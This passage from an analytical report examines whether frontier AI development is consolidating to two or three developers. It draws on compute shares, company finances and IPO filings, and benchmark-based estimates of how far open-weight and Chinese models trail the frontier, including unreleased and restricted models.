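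The clearest proof of a manufacturing limit would be a developer under no export controls that had the money and staff to build a frontier model but couldn't buy or rent enough chips from anyone for a year or more, while its rivals could. If the number of frontier developers dropped to two or three even though factories had spare capacity and the prices of memory and rented chips were falling, chip manufacturing would not be the reason.

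## Will only two or three developers be able to pay for frontier AI?

Even if factories can make enough chips for everybody, a developer still has to pay for them. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Few companies earn that much in a year, but a developer doesn't have to if investors, or a parent company with large profits from other businesses, will supply the money.

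### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI compute increased their share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the owners often don't use the chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, while Google and Meta need many of theirs for purposes other than building their own frontier models. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

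Who can stay at the frontier depends more on use than on ownership. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five developers in December 2025. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
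| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have been ahead, because their intervals overlap so much. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published the electrical power of its data centres over time. It rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI laboratories and everything else.

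The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and these developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and these developers used about half. The rest ran smaller developers' workloads, open-weight models, image generators and recommendation systems.

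These figures include *inference*, which means running finished models for customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so a rival with half as many chips and hardly any customers could have done as much research. But with fewer customers, that rival would have less money for chips the following year.

### What happens if two developers keep outgrowing the rest

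Epoch AI uses a simple example to show how compute could become concentrated. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. After t years it is 20% × (4/3)^t, which is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. The formula passes 100% after about 5.6 years, so these growth rates can't both continue for longer than that.

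The assumptions are close to what happened recently. The two companies probably had 15–20% of operational compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. But Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and doesn't think a couple of years are enough to establish a trend.

Growth would become much harder once the two developers used most of the world's chips, because they could no longer expand by outbidding other users and could grow only as fast as the industry builds capacity. Epoch AI estimates that growing fourfold every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Since $1 trillion is already almost 1% of world output, spending that much would be possible only if AI were making the whole economy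 grow much faster.

Growth by other developers could also use up the room for expansion sooner. If all five in the table grew at this pace from a combined 38%, they would reach 100% in less than three and a half years. None could then keep growing that fast without taking chips from the others.

Even a share of 84% wouldn't necessarily shut out a third developer. If world compute tripled every year for five years, it would be 243 times as large, and the remaining 16% would be nearly 40 times today's total. A third company could use a small part of that to train models far better than today's. But the leaders would be training with much more compute, so the third company's models might not be at the frontier.

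### The loop from revenue to better models

A developer can use the revenue from one model to pay for the compute that trains the next. If the new model is better, it brings in more revenue. Investors speed this up by supplying money before customers do.

The loop widens the leader's advantage only if extra compute brings in enough extra revenue. Suppose the leader has twice its rival's compute and both spend all their revenue on more. The ratio between them grows if the leader earns three times as much as the rival, since it then buys three times as much new compute, but shrinks if the leader earns only one and a half times as much.

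Recent experience doesn't suggest that the loop reliably protects a leader. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's, according to Mint, and OpenAI finished the year with about one and a half times as much compute. But in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on a smaller budget by concentrating on tools that write software, which became the largest source of business for both companies.

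Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI and is now using the loop itself. In April alone, it agreed to large expansions of its deals with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. The lead could change again just as quickly. Mint reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter, helped by discounts, and that many heavy users have begun switching to cheaper models.

### How the leading developers pay

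Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November. The offering and a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, raised a total of $119.5 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). About $1.9 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, and the company received the rest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, reports that the company already had $131 billion on hand.

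Anthropic's future bills are larger still. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports $895.4 billion in spending commitments, and a later filing raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Of the $895.4 billion, about $70 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. In October 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*, so it needs to keep growing or keep raising money to meet these commitments.

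Anthropic's reported losses make its financial position look worse than it is. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Anthropic had borrowed money that lenders could convert into shares, and the recorded value of this debt rose as the shares became more valuable. The operating loss for the third quarter was only $567 million.

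Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year compared with a year earlier. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue.

OpenAI is much further from breaking even. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. It has just raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. At the third-quarter rate, $20 billion would cover less than six months of losses. OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

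The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI leaves out the partners' share. Sales through these partners made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. If the partners kept a quarter of that, a hypothetical figure, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $15 billion by OpenAI's method, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

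OpenAI's sales are also uncertain. In October it put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, roughly $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*.

Even Google, which can draw on advertising income to pay for AI, no longer pays for everything out of its own earnings. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.6 billion and a net profit of $26 billion in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, but its capital spending of $51.4 billion was $9.1 billion more than the cash its business brought in. It also borrowed $28.7 billion and raised $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter. Alphabet's $265 billion in cash and securities could cover a gap of that size every quarter for seven years, but it expects to spend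 significantly more in 2027.

### Two finalists, but which two?

Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that the race is now between Anthropic and Google. He thinks money often turns directly into better models, and that Anthropic's share sale gave it a source of money that OpenAI doesn't have. In his view, if OpenAI went public now, investors would compare it with Anthropic and demand a heavy discount. A low valuation would leave OpenAI with less cash and weaken its pitch to investors about its future. Google, meanwhile, has its own chips, cloud, models and customers.

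Earlier in the year, *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (Noahpinion) put a different pair in the lead, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up at that point, and Google was one of the followers. The essay suggests that cybersecurity could strengthen the two leaders, because a company facing attackers with very good AI has to buy AI at least as good to defend itself. In May, Epoch AI also expected Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of compute, though it thought Google DeepMind was definitely still in the race.

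Ranking developers by compute at the end of 2025 gives yet another pair, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of the three companies drops out under one reasonable way of choosing two. This is good evidence that at least three developers are still serious contenders, and that a forecast of two finalists depends heavily on whether the forecaster looks at revenue, chips or access to capital. It also depends on the date, since OpenAI was far ahead in total revenue only a year ago. Pejic supports his choice with a figure of 55% for Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on direct access to models, which comes from Menlo Ventures, a firm that has a joint investment fund with Anthropic.

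If Anthropic and Google were the last two developers, counting them as fully independent companies would exaggerate how much competition was left. Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, rents computing capacity to it and helps sell its models.

### The developers who haven't gone away

Predictions that Meta and SpaceXAI would fall out of the race look premature. Meta is still near the top of the Arena ranking, and its Muse agent competes with ChatGPT for consumers. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that SpaceXAI's parent raised $75 billion in its own public offering in June. The French company Mistral and several Chinese developers still release strong models with far less money than the American leaders.

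SpaceXAI's recent behaviour is harder to interpret, because a company that meant to win by having more compute than everyone else would not normally rent so much of it to a direct competitor. SpaceXAI has rented all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a deal that runs to May 2029, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

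SpaceXAI may be able to make more money renting out compute than developing AI, in which case the deal could be an early sign that it is withdrawing from frontier development. But it also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the compute it was using at the end of 2025. Either way, the deal shows that a developer can quickly get a lot of compute without building a data centre, even from a rival. Rented compute is less secure than a developer's own, however. Either side can end this agreement with 90 days' notice, and PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion.

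Several companies could afford to enter but haven't tried very hard. Microsoft and Amazon mostly rely on other companies' models, according to Pejic, though Epoch AI says it doesn't know how large their own projects are. Both companies could fund a frontier developer of their own if their partners became too expensive or failed. So more companies can pay for frontier AI than are now at the frontier, and a drop to two or three developers might mean that the others had decided it wasn't worth the money.

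Falling costs help smaller developers too. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, an essay by tmychow from about early 2025, attributes the hundredfold increase in effective compute between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to a tenfold gain from better algorithms and a tenfold gain from hardware. If algorithms improve tenfold over two years, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. Chips also become roughly 30% more cost-effective annually. Together these would cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost roughly $60 million in two years.

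These savings let a follower match the leaders' older models cheaply, but they don't make frontier models cheaper to develop if the leaders spend their own savings on still larger ones. A developer willing to stay two years behind might survive on a modest budget and take the customers who want a low price. That would hold down the leaders' profits, but it would give the follower little power to resist a leader whose AI was much more capable.

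### How many developers the market can support

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra set out the main reasons for concentration in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). A frontier model is very expensive to train but serving one more customer costs little, so a company's average cost per customer falls as it gains customers. One general model can also do work that used to require many separate programs. They found fierce competition among the leading developers at the time, but worried that one company might later dominate the market, or that companies owning compute or other inputs might favour their own models.

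The calculation used for chip factories gives a rough idea of how many developers could survive. William Blair, an investment bank, expects Anthropic to have revenue of $414 billion in 2030, and OpenAI is aiming for $446 billion. Suppose these two figures add up to the whole market's revenue, and half of it is left after the cost of serving customers. That leaves $430 billion a year to pay for research and training, which is enough for four developers if staying at the frontier costs each one $100 billion a year, but only two if it costs $200 billion.

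Four developers might be too many even at the lower cost, because more competition usually lowers prices and leaves less money to share. A bigger market may not make room for more developers either. If customers quickly switch to the best model, each developer has a reason to spend any extra income on a better one, so the cost of staying competitive rises with the market.

How quickly customers switch therefore matters. According to tmychow, in early 2025 a typical model spent only three weeks among the five most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. Consumers may be more loyal, as they have been to Google's search engine. That could protect a large consumer business like OpenAI's for longer, but it would also make it harder for a new company with a slightly better chatbot to win customers.

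The essay argues that the future of the market depends on how the technology develops. If models stopped improving, open-weight versions would catch up, and most of the profit would go to whoever had the best products. If progress slowed and depended on particular research ideas, several developers might each dominate a niche. Only a few developers would survive if more compute kept producing better models until AI could do most of what people can. This is also the case in which a decisive lead seems most plausible.

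The essay estimated that a training run in 2028 would cost about $19 billion. The data centre for it would cost far more, $152–304 billion, because it would last about four years and each run would use it for only three months. Even the lower figure would have taken all of Microsoft's cash and a further year of its free cash flow. Alphabet now expects to spend $195–205 billion on capital projects in 2026. That covers much more than one training facility, but companies have found far more money than the essay assumed they could easily spare.

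*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, from the free-market think tank AEI, objects to counting companies at all. It argues that innovation creates market structure and that it makes little sense to treat innovative companies as interchangeable. OpenAI's loss of its revenue lead fits this view well. But the objection addresses whether large companies innovate, and a very innovative industry could still put one company in a position to dominate everyone else.

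Other critics think the owners of infrastructure will do best whichever developer wins. According to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, developers' growing need for compute puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the best position to profit. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that these and other large technology companies are using their existing market power to exclude competitors in AI. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic and supply much of its compute, so they would gain from its success even if their own models failed.

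### A crash could leave fewer developers

All of these forecasts assume that funding continues. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Anthropic and OpenAI would be more vulnerable to a drop in AI sales than Google, which could fall back on advertising. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but it must still pay for the compute it has ordered. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If sales fell by a third from October's rate, to $54 billion a year, they would no longer cover the $70 billion of commitments due in the next year, let alone salaries and other costs. Anthropic's reserves would probably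 carry it through a short slump. OpenAI would be in trouble much sooner because its operating losses already exceed its revenue.

A crash would also help newcomers in one way, because struggling data centres would rent or sell their chips cheaply. But chips lose their value much faster than railway lines. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms are missing this time. It suggests that research on open-weight models might be the lasting benefit if the bubble bursts, provided regulators support it.

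The argument that a crash would concentrate the industry is fairly convincing about who would survive, but less convincing about whether any survivor would gain a decisive lead. A crash would probably follow disappointing demand or slow progress, and either would leave the survivors with less money for the next model. Two or three companies might then control the AI market with systems too weak to let them dominate anything else.

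### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have studied the links between AI developers and cloud companies but have mostly left them in place. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute, and harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change suppliers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and had decided by March 2025 that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules.

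Merger law is poorly suited to this problem because a cloud company can greatly influence an AI developer without buying it. In the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a former FTC litigation official argues that hyperscalers are taking controlling stakes in AI companies, and so making the industry serve their infrastructure. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, at least, are not controlling, because their shares carry no votes and a company the founders own has 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

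But Amazon and Google can put pressure on Anthropic even without votes, because they supply its compute, help sell its models and offer models of their own. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing or access to capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An authority could require them to treat all developers equally, but that wouldn't help a developer that couldn't afford the ordinary price.

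### What would settle the question

Compute shares should provide early evidence. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and followed Epoch AI's illustration, they would have about 27% at the end of 2026 and 36% at the end of 2027. If their share stayed close to 20%, that would be evidence against these two taking over the supply. If a different pair held a larger share, that would be evidence of consolidation, but not around the two companies usually expected to win.

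OpenAI's attempt to raise money in 2027 is a more direct test of whether cost can force out a leading developer. If investors give it enough for several more years, Pejic's two-horse race will look like a misreading of one bad year. If OpenAI still has competitive models and plenty of users but has to sell itself or stop training at the frontier, cost will have forced out one of the strongest developers. Meta could probably afford to continue, so if it gave up, the most likely explanation would be that being third or fourth wasn't profitable.

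## How long leads last, and what secrecy hides

A developer with enough money and chips can stay near the frontier, but its budget is a poor guide to how far ahead or behind it is. Nobody can observe a time lead directly, so researchers estimate it from *benchmarks*, standard tests for AI models. They work out when the leader's models first scored as well as the follower's best model does now.

### How test scores become months

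Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI used the index to measure how far open-weight models trail *closed* models, whose developers keep the parameters private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the frontier had been no better than that model. The day's lag is the time since that date, and Epoch AI averaged the daily lags.

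A follower's lag is shorter when measured just after it releases a model than just before its next release. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. If nobody then released a better open-weight model, the open-weight lag would keep growing and pass six months by the end of May.

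The scores also have margins of error. Epoch AI's main estimate is an average lag of four months, which counts a follower as level with an older frontier model unless that model scores significantly better. If the follower has to score strictly higher, the average lag in the same data is six months.

Almost all of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. A time lead is strictly the second, which requires a forecast. The two are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same pace. A follower that was six months behind when it lost access to rented chips might need a year to reach the level the leader had then.

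Turning a gap in points into months is no more reliable. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 ECI points between open-weight and closed models. According to Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in late November 2026, or about 14 points a year. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 in April, so the frontier has since risen at roughly 25 points a year, and at that pace 8 points is less than four months. (Epoch AI revises its scores from time to time, so the recent pace is approximate.)

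### How much depends on the test

In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
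| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning software flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The tests in the first two rows have become too easy to separate the best models, so GLM-5.2 appears to have caught up if you look only at those. The last two tests still leave the best models plenty of room to improve. PortBench is also non-public, so developers can't prepare for it. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

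Developers' own figures can make a lag look much shorter. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own scores implied about two. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The analysis used imperfect data, but Epoch AI also warns that its own public benchmarks probably understate the gap.

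Other errors make a model look weaker than it is. Testers often rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, and a badly configured copy can do worse than the original. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of the scores Z.ai had published. Even so, the model's maths scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI didn't use a prompt that Z.ai had written.

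In October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found that the American lead over China on one test, LiveBench, had shrunk to a record low of 3%, from 15% early in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's best model had scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. Like Abiri's figure, this percentage gap can't be converted into months.

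### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

In some of those changes, a developer replaced its own model. Globaia counts only 12 times that the record passed from one developer to another, even over a longer period, so at least five of the 17 changes probably left the same company in front. A company can therefore stay in the lead longer than any one of its models.

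The releases of November 2026 continued the pattern. PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026), the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's index.

Seven weeks is much shorter than the three-to-nine-month lead that *AI 2027* gives its leading company. Even if progress sped up tenfold, a seven-week lead would amount to only about 16 months of progress at the old pace, far short of the decades in the military comparisons. The public record is therefore fairly strong evidence that no American developer has had a commanding lead since early 2024, at least in released models.

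### Open-weight and Chinese followers

Most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 have been Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models is largely the same gap as the lag of Chinese models. The two can still differ, because some Chinese models are not open-weight. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the gap in hacking ability between frontier models and open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in that attack than a model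 seven months older that had not been at the frontier, so it trailed the frontier by more than seven months on that test.

UK AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber in October. The tests differ, so the lag may not have grown, but the results give little sign that it kept shrinking.

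Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the frontier since 2023, and every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, gives a lag of six and a half months.

| Follower | Who measured it | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
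| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, April 2026 | General | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 |
| Chinese models | Epoch AI, since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Chinese models | 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 |

These estimates overlap in their data and methods, but the 2026 estimates all fall between four and eight months. That is good evidence for a lag of about half a year between the best released models.

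It also explains why claims that China has caught up don't last. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's rankings for front-end coding, which means building the part of a program that users see. Soon afterwards, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Both results can be right, because building an attractive web page and breaking into a browser are different skills, and the second matters more in a dispute about who could dominate whom.

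In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe the gap between open and closed models as widening and narrowing in cycles. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and *agentic* models, which carry out long tasks with tools. In each era, a frontier company jumps ahead with a new approach, and others then work out what it did and copy it. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before.

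That trend rests on three data points. It also measures how long open models take to match a given model, and the leader keeps releasing better ones in the meantime. Open models could match the first agentic model faster than they matched any earlier target and still be as far behind the newest one as before.

### What closes a lead

A follower can often catch up without the leader's published research, though that is the most obvious route. Cloutier and colleagues describe reverse engineering that starts from a product anyone can use. Once the leader has shown that an approach works, its rivals can stop spending money on approaches that don't. Chinese developers then spread the results further by releasing open-weight models. By August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

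Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. In 2025 Meta rebuilt its AI work around a new laboratory and hired researchers from its rivals to work there. In April 2026 the laboratory's Muse Spark model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a level the best models had passed only two months earlier. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so hiring explains only part of this result.

The flow of people from the United States to China seems to be much weaker. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She says Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have too few chips to let researchers try many ideas. But a few people can matter a lot. The head of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned from the United States, and one person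 who knows which experiments failed could save a developer that is behind months of work.

Distillation has attracted the most attention this year. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it works. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. The committee wants tougher measures against China, so its findings need independent support. Qian gives some on the second point, noting that Chinese developers buy specialised training data from abroad.

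Distillation also seems to have limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. A developer that distills a rival's model can learn only from that model's outputs, and American companies train their public models to refuse many hacking requests. Distillation would then copy dangerous skills much less well than everyday ones.

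American companies and the government are now cracking down on distillation and limiting access to rented chips. Tom's Hardware cites both restrictions in forecasting a nine-month Chinese lag. If the lag is still six months at the end of 2027, Chinese developers needed American models less than the committee thinks, but if it grows, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

Stealing the leader's weights, the trained parameters of its model, would be the quickest way to close a lead. The thief would have the leader's model the same day, but not whatever the leader was training next. There is much less evidence of weight theft than of distillation, but that is only mildly reassuring, since the victim might not notice a theft and the thief would have strong reasons to hide it.

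AI is also making break-ins cheaper. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. This work used to need a specialist. However, an AI developer's servers are harder to get into than an out-of-date browser.

A follower can match the leader's earlier capabilities with much less compute. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Gaps this large would put China years behind if compute alone determined progress.

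Epoch AI's figures for two models show how much less computation a later model can need to reach a similar level of capability. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or one eleventh as many. Their ECI scores were 150.0 and 148.2, a difference within the margin of error.

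Better algorithms alone would not explain that. At the rate tmychow's figures imply, they would cut the compute needed to a little over half in six months, but Moonshot used only 9%. Distillation may account for much of the rest, because a company that trains its model on answers from an OpenAI or Anthropic model doesn't count the compute spent on the original in its own total. Moonshot may also have tuned its model to the benchmarks, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

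### A tie that hides a four-month lead

All the measured lags compare models that developers have released, or at least shown to testers. Suppose developers A and B both release models in July that get the same score. A finished its model in June, and B finished its model in February. The public scores show a tie, but B reached that level four months before A. If both improve at the same pace, B is still four months ahead.

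The true lead is the public lead plus the leader's delay before release minus the follower's delay, so the public lead is accurate only when both delays are equal. If American developers typically waited three months and Chinese developers only one, the measured six-month gap between their models would actually be eight months. It would be four months if the delays were reversed.

Developers can use a model for their own research before they have trained it to behave well with customers, so it may be useful inside the company some time before anyone there would call it finished.

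Keeping a model inside the company also blocks most of the ways followers catch up. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, or study a product that isn't on sale. Employees can still leave and spies can still get in, though a rival may not know what to look for. But withholding a model costs the leader revenue, as Christiano argued, and a company with Anthropic's or OpenAI's bills can't afford to withhold everything for long.

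### What developers held back in 2026

The best evidence about internal models comes from OpenAI. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's own measure of how well its models predict the next word in a text before OpenAI trains them in particular skills. Lower scores are better. Parekh read the scores off the chart as about 0.87 for GPT-5.3-Codex (released in February), 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model.

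The unreleased model is therefore further ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra than GPT-6.2 Astra is of GPT-6 Astra. At the average pace since February, the remaining 0.03 represents two or three months of progress. That is only a rough guide. Pachocki himself says the measure doesn't correspond to any one task and misses what a model gains by reasoning before it answers. Each company also uses its own data, so the chart can't show whether OpenAI's internal model is better than Anthropic's.

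This is reason enough to doubt the tie on Epoch AI's index, since either company could be ahead with an unreleased model. OpenAI would lead, for example, if it had a model two or three months better than its public one and Anthropic had nothing comparable. Parekh reports that insiders at both companies fear what their unreleased models can do, which suggests that both have stronger models than they have released.

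A developer can also restrict a model without hiding it. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, but it has announced that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release, but CAISI still tested it. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5 and 36 points behind Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index can miss restricted models because it includes only models with enough public test results. Its data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score.

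A developer is much less able to surprise others with a restricted model than with a secret one. Governments have tested some restricted models, customers talk about them, and rivals at least know what they have to match. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as good as Mythos within months.

Developers also publish less about how they build their models. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of GPT-4 and, with much less confidence, GPT-5, but its data have no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training compute used to be one of the better clues to how capable an unseen model might be. Pachocki's chart is unusual because, as Parekh says, frontier companies rarely share such measures.

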